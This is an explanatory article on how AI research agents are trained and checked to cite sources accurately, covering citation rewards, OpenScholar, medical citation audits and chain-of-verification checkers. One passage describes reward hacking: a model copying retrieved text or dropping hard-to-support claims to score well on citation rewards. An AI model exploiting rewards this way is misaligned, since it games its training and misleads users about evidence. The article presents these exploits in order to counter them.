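Each mark is 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose an answer to the coffee question earns full marks on two rubrics with a weight of 1 each, one for giving the 200mg limit and one for distinguishing instant from filtered coffee. Its overall score is 1. If a third rubric with a weight of −1 penalised copying sources word for word, an answer that also did this would score 0.5.

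The agent received a separate reward for citations. This reward combined an F1 score for how well the citations supported the claims with a check that their identifiers were valid.

During this second stage of training, the agent's score on a test of scientific questions rose from 72.3 to 88.3, compared with 79.6 for OpenAI's deep research agent. The test measures other qualities besides citation precision and recall, and the training used all the rewards together, so we can't tell how much of the 16-point gain came from the citation reward. The trained agent cost about $0.002 per question, while OpenAI's cost $1.80.

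A model could exploit a reward of this kind by copying retrieved text, because a copied sentence always has support. Shao and colleagues identify this trick and counter it during training by having a language model compare several answers to the same question and write new negative rubrics to penalize any tricks it detects.

Another exploit is to leave out claims that are hard to support, which raised both recall and precision to 100% in the earlier worked example. Rubrics that require particular facts make this less rewarding, but only for facts that somebody thought to put in the rubric.

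*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) makes both exploits harder for questions that take several steps to answer. It breaks each question into small facts that the agent has to establish. The agent earns credit for a fact only if it names the people or things involved and cites a page that supports the fact. The fact must also connect to the final answer through other supported facts, so the agent gets no credit for a supported but irrelevant fact.

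Neither reward requires the model to have used the page it cites. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) tries to reward that by corrupting the cited evidence and measuring whether the model becomes less confident that the evidence is helpful. If someone changed 200mg to 900mg on the HSE page and the model's confidence stayed the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the page. This is one of the few remedies aimed at faithfulness, though a model might learn to spot corrupted text without using uncorrupted text more carefully.

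### Systems built around a library

Some systems control what the model can search as well as how it cites. OpenScholar, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built with the University of Washington, answers scientific questions from 45 million open-access papers. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), OpenScholar searches an index of short extracts from the papers' full text, and a model trained for scientific writing then answers with citations. Ai2 has published the model, the index and the data.

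The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Nature Asia (2026), summarising it for the press, reports that citation hallucinations fell substantially and that OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than those of human experts about 50% to 70% of the time. At the lower end of that range, the two were about equal. Helpful answers also aren't necessarily well supported by their sources, as the early audit of search engines showed. The researchers say that such systems can't fully automate literature reviews.

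A fixed library excludes many unreliable pages but also some useful ones. OpenScholar would be a good place to look for studies of caffeine in pregnancy, but its library doesn't include the HSE's public advice, which isn't a scientific paper, or papers available only to subscribers.

*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* found that two reviewers could verify all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors. For the general chatbots ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Zhipu Qingyan, the figure was between 0% and 15%. Most of these chatbots' unverifiable citations weren't made up. Gemini fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 citations mentioned a guideline without enough detail to identify it. The reviewers checked only whether the sources existed, not whether they supported the advice.

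### A checker for medical references

A medical test of a separate checker has produced some of the best results so far. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a medRxiv preprint by Shin, Lee and colleagues. Three models with web search turned on wrote 270 reviews of cardiology topics, and the researchers compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

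Only 0.6% of the faulty references, or fewer than one in 500 of all references, were pure fabrications. This is good evidence that models with search now rarely invent medical papers outright. In 77% of the faulty references, the PubMed identifier was real but belonged to a different article.

The researchers then tested a method called chain-of-verification on 270 references that experts had already judged. In its general form, a model writes questions that would expose mistakes in a draft, answers them separately, and uses the answers to correct the draft. The method caught 60 of the 62 faulty references, including every fabrication and every wrong identifier. It passed 98.6% of the 208 good references, wrongly flagging about three.

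If the checker did as well on everything the models wrote, deleting the references it flagged would reduce the faulty share from 11.5% to about 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and from 29.6% to about 1.4% for Gemini. The test included only 62 faulty references, so the true share it catches could plausibly be from 89% to 99%, and other medical fields might be harder.

Yesil Science says the main fault is citing real papers for claims they don't contain. An identifier that leads to the wrong article is a different fault and easier to detect, because a program could look up the identifier and compare the title without understanding the claim or the paper. The test therefore doesn't show that the checker would detect a correctly identified paper that fails to support its claim.

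### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

A checker built on a model similar to the one that wrote the answer may make the same mistakes. If the first model misreads the HSE page as allowing two cups of any coffee, the checker may misread it the same way. Suppose 20 of an answer's 100 citations are bad. A checker that misses 10% of them would leave two, but one that misses half because it tends to make the same mistakes would leave ten. Testing a checker on planted errors could hide this problem, because planted errors aren't the ones the first model would make.

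Using another company's model may not help much, because models from different companies can share mistakes too, as Ding and colleagues' comparison suggested.

We can still expect a similar model to catch some mistakes, because checking is often easier than writing. *Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) relies on this difference. Its agent answers difficult search questions and checks each of its own proposed answers before deciding whether to continue. The method verifies answers rather than citations, but the same reasoning applies to citations. A writer may have to combine many pages, which Hirsch and colleagues' agents did badly, while a checker can compare one claim with one passage.

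Developers can reduce the overlap further by giving the checker the claim and the source but not the writer's reasoning, which might bias the check. They can also leave some checks to ordinary software, which can confirm that a web address works, that an identifier matches the title, and that a quotation appears word for word in the source. The software makes mistakes too, but not by repeating the model's misreading of the text.

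A model or a person still has to judge whether a source supports a claim. People should review those judgments by checking a sample of the citations that the checker accepted. The system should also tell readers when it has removed a claim, or the answer may look complete when it isn't.

### Who has to check

Courts and journals mostly make the person who submits the work responsible for checking it. In US federal courts, Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing, and some judges have required them to certify that a person has checked any text written by AI. The High Court in England ruled in June 2025 that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors holds authors responsible for AI-assisted material, including its citations.

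These rules mean that an author can't blame the chatbot, but they don't require developers to verify citations before showing them, or ensure that anyone else will. CIDRAP reports that checking references isn't a standard part of peer review. According to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in which an audit found fabricated references. Journals could catch many fabricated references by running an automatic check on every submission and asking authors to explain any reference the check can't match.
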